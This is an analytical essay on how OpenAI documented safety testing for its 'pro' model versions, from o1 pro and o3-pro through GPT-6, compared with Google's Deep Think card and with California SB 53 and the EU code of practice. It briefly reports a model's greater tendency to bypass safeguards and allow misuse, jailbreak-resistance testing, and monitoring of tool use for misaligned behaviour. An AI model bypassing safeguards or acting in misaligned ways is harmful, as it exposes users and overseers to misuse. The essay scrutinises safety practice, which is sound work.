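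OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below High in April but treated gpt-5-thinking as High in August, as a precaution. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and said it was mainly preparing for future updates. Since the two models had such similar scores, the change in classification seems to reflect increased caution more than increased capability.

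The missing biology test of o3-pro is harder to defend because its result could have changed a decision. A high enough score would have moved o3-pro across the threshold and required safeguards that OpenAI had not considered necessary for o3. By the time OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, it had already decided to apply the stronger safeguards whatever the result.

OpenAI already had the facts behind this reasoning in June, since it had reported o3's closeness to the threshold and the possible effect of longer runs in the o3 system card. It could fairly reply that it adopted the reasoning only in August, and that a company should be free to become more careful without condemning its earlier releases.

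The test would probably not have shown that o3-pro had reached High capability. Extra computation added little on most of the independent benchmarks, and OpenAI did not report definitive evidence of High capability even after testing gpt-5-thinking-pro. Brundage's guess that o3-pro belonged at the same level as o3 therefore looks right, but most of the evidence for it comes from other models or from after the launch.

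## How OpenAI documented comparable releases before and after o3-pro

OpenAI had no consistent practice for documenting models when it released o3-pro. It had published system cards for its major models since GPT-4 in 2023. Before that year's AI safety summit in Britain, it called the cards a key part of its approach to accountability. But no law required them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that the industry's transparency commitments were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish a card.

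### o1, deep research and GPT-4.1

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1 and o1 pro with a system card that included some results from a different version of o1. Readers became suspicious because o1 did worse on some tests than o1-preview, the model it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained, in messages that Mowshowitz reproduces, that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released model was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

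OpenAI uses the Preparedness tests to rule out dangerous abilities, but a low score from a weaker version cannot rule out much about a stronger one. A model that follows instructions poorly may also fail a test because it mishandles its tools, even when it has the knowledge to pass. METR, which tested o1 for OpenAI, estimated that around 70 percent of the failures it observed were probably spurious. Mowshowitz would still have been surprised if o1 had been High in any category, but he worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to misclassify a later model that was High.

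OpenAI later revised the o1 card to specify which version of the model each test had used. The refusal tests used the released o1, while the Preparedness tests and outside red-teaming used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI reasoned that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had brought only incremental improvements. It made a similar argument for o3-pro six months later, but the argument was weaker for o1 because the additional training had changed the weights.

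The card was even less clear about o1 pro, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether any of the results covered that model. He asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to o1 and which to o1 pro, but had received no substantive answer when he published two days later. The single sentence in the o3-pro release notes was a small improvement because it pointed readers to the card OpenAI thought they should use.

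Deep research, a ChatGPT tool that browses the web and writes long reports, ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI launched it for Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 but did not publish its system card until 25 February, when it opened the tool to its other paying customers. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done its safety testing before the first launch. If so, no one was given an untested product, but for three weeks outsiders could not check. The timing also fits one explanation Mowshowitz later suggested for o3-pro's lack of a card, that OpenAI did not count a product for $200-a-month subscribers as a full release.

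OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, also said that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3.

Heidecke's argument is reasonable for severe risks, since a weaker model will rarely cross a threshold that a stronger one has not reached. It is less convincing for everyday misuse, because a model can be less capable than the frontier and still behave worse than its predecessor. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, which later tested o3-pro, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in such findings. OpenAI could not have made the same argument for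 o3-pro, which it was selling as an improvement on o3.

### The "strong proxies" explanation

The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the first to explain how the company handled safety testing for a pro version. Because gpt-5-thinking-pro was gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, OpenAI considered gpt-5-thinking's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro version's and did not rerun the tests.

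In August OpenAI claimed that one product's results also hold for another, which went further than its statement in the June o3-pro release notes that two products shared a model. The August claim could be tested, but OpenAI did not publish such a test, even on a small sample of its questions about refusals, jailbreaks or made-up answers, so readers had to take its word for how strong the proxies were.

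Biology was the exception, since OpenAI tested the pro version there. It also treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology with or without parallel test-time compute. This clarified whether the safeguards described for the ordinary version also applied to the pro version, which OpenAI had left vague with o3-pro.

OpenAI published no hacking results for gpt-5-thinking-pro, although its results for related models gave it some reason to test the pro version. In simulated network attacks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, solving one scenario without help in two of thirty attempts, while the larger model solved none. OpenAI thought this was likely because gpt-5-thinking's runs were typically shorter. Run length therefore probably affected the results, though parallel chains would not necessarily help as much as a single longer run. Both models remained well below the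 High threshold in cybersecurity, and the pro version probably would have too.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI was less explicit about its next pro versions. It released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, but the introduction to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names only GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking and published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), whose title doesn't mention Pro.

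That led two researchers to complain in a post that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without safety tests. They later corrected the post to acknowledge o3-pro, but still recommended that a small independent team test such products soon after release. They pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro had needed a separate biology test, as GPT-5's pro version had, or whether OpenAI had tested it internally.

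A missing result mattered less here than it had for o3-pro, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability in biology and cybersecurity and had safeguards in place for both.

Seven weeks later, in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI repeated the "strong proxies" explanation but added that it makes an exception and tests a pro version separately when it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". OpenAI did not mention the complaint, and it had already made such an exception for GPT-5, so the timing is not good evidence that the criticism changed its practice.

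The rule is sensible, but OpenAI did not explain how it had applied it to each test. It gave results for GPT-5.5 Pro on several biology tests and one hacking benchmark, and explained why it skipped another. It gave no results for the fifteen simulated network attacks and did not say why. GPT-5.5 succeeded in fourteen of them, and OpenAI attributed its improvement over earlier models to persistence. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5's performance on its own hacking tests was still rising at the highest limits it tried, 50 million tokens per attempt for short tasks and 100 million for simulated attacks, so more computation seemed to matter in this area. The omission was unlikely to affect the classification, though, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High and had separately used large amounts of computation to check for Critical.

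Even when OpenAI tested the pro version, the results could be hard to find. It mentioned GPT-5.5 Pro's score on tacit laboratory knowledge in one sentence but left it off the accompanying chart, although Mowshowitz had wanted o3-pro to appear on the charts.

### Practice since GPT-5.6

OpenAI still appears to publish system cards for underlying models and not for their pro versions, but "pro" is no longer always a separate product. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists pro as a mode that developers can switch on in GPT-5.6, independently of reasoning effort. OpenAI also introduced an "ultra" mode, in which a model divides its work among subagents.

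OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaces single scores on many tests with curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort. This improves on the o3 card because readers can see whether an ability is still growing at the highest setting. In an August document on updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs everyday safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

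"Upper bound" is too strong. A month earlier, OpenAI had called its GPT-5.6 capability tests a lower bound, as it had with o3. Pro mode is also a separate setting, so a test at maximum effort does not necessarily cover it.

OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology, so the next threshold is Critical. A model would reach it if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI uses three tests as indicators:

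| Test | Level of concern | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether variants of a virus shell will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given | 0.529 |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 30% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| DNA sequence design | 90% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.7% |

The levels of concern for proteins and DNA differ from those in the GPT-5.5 card because OpenAI has since revised them, drawing on a survey of 20 experts. It gave no results here for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the pro version of the largest GPT-5.6 model. For proteins and DNA this hardly matters, since the scores are so far below the level of concern that extra computation would be very unlikely to close the gap. The virus shell test is much closer, and a pro result would be most useful there. (The virus is AAV, which gene therapies use to carry genes, and OpenAI treats the test only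 as a possible proxy for more dangerous design work.)

OpenAI used a better kind of proxy in cybersecurity. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol with high test-time compute against well-protected software, found that it did not reach the Critical level, and applied the same conclusion to the smaller Terra and Luna models. If the strongest model cannot do something, the weaker ones probably can't either. Judging a pro version by the results of a weaker system is much less reliable.

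GPT-6 has made the "Pro" label more confusing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, while GPT-6 Pro uses the more capable GPT-6 Astra. A subscriber who moves the slider to Pro therefore gets a different model, and Sol's test results would be a poor guide to it. Developers can still use Pro mode in the older sense, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists among the features GPT-6 shares with GPT-5.6.

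The relevant document for GPT-6 Pro is thus OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which is the highest level, so extra computation cannot move it past another threshold in that category. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public products for misaligned behaviour, which should include GPT-6 Pro. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports how often Astra resists all of a given number of attempts, which is more informative than a single-attempt score for a system that may generate several answers to each question.

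OpenAI has begun to document some products that use an existing model. In September 2026 it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card for "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on that model. This is close to what Brundage wanted for o3-pro, because dots differ from Astra mainly in the system around the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, with separate sections on jailbreaks, made-up answers and alignment, and its *Deployment safety* page lists documents for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Given these examples, it would be hard to argue that a short addendum for a pro version is too much work.

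The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on 17 November and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI offers both in its Work and Codex products but has not changed the models available in regular ChatGPT conversations. GPT-6 Pro still runs on GPT-6 Astra there, so regular chat has no GPT-6.2 equivalent of o3-pro yet.

### Google's card for Deep Think

In August 2025, Google released a similar product, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Unlike OpenAI with o3-pro, Google published a separate model card, in which it reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

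The comparison is inexact because Google had also used new reinforcement learning techniques to teach the model to use longer reasoning. OpenAI presents its pro versions as the same underlying model, so Google had a stronger reason to test again. But Google's card shows that a company can test and document a slow, expensive version of a model in time for its release.

### What the law now requires

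Adler's point about voluntary reports no longer applies to the largest companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer can put this information in a system card.

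SB 53 was not yet law when OpenAI released o3-pro, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train o3. Even if the law had applied, o3-pro would probably not have needed a new report. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, and o3-pro had the same weights as o3, so it is hard to call o3-pro a new model or a substantial modification of o3. The law could be read as applying to the version customers receive, but that is a less natural reading of the text.

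SB 53 leaves companies much of the decision about when a modification is big enough to need a report. It does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they make that decision. They can face penalties for failing to follow those frameworks or for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company claiming today that an old card contained "full safety details" about a stronger product would therefore have more reason to make sure the claim was true.

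The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, fits o3-pro better. Companies that follow it give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. One of the code's examples is a material change in capabilities because the model uses more computation when it runs. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before offering the new version to customers.

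The obligations behind the code began in August 2025, also too late for o3-pro. Under the code, OpenAI would have had to consider whether the extra computation made a material difference, and could not have relied on the shared weights alone. If it had good grounds to think the difference was not material, it could have left the report unchanged. The public might have learned little about this decision, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
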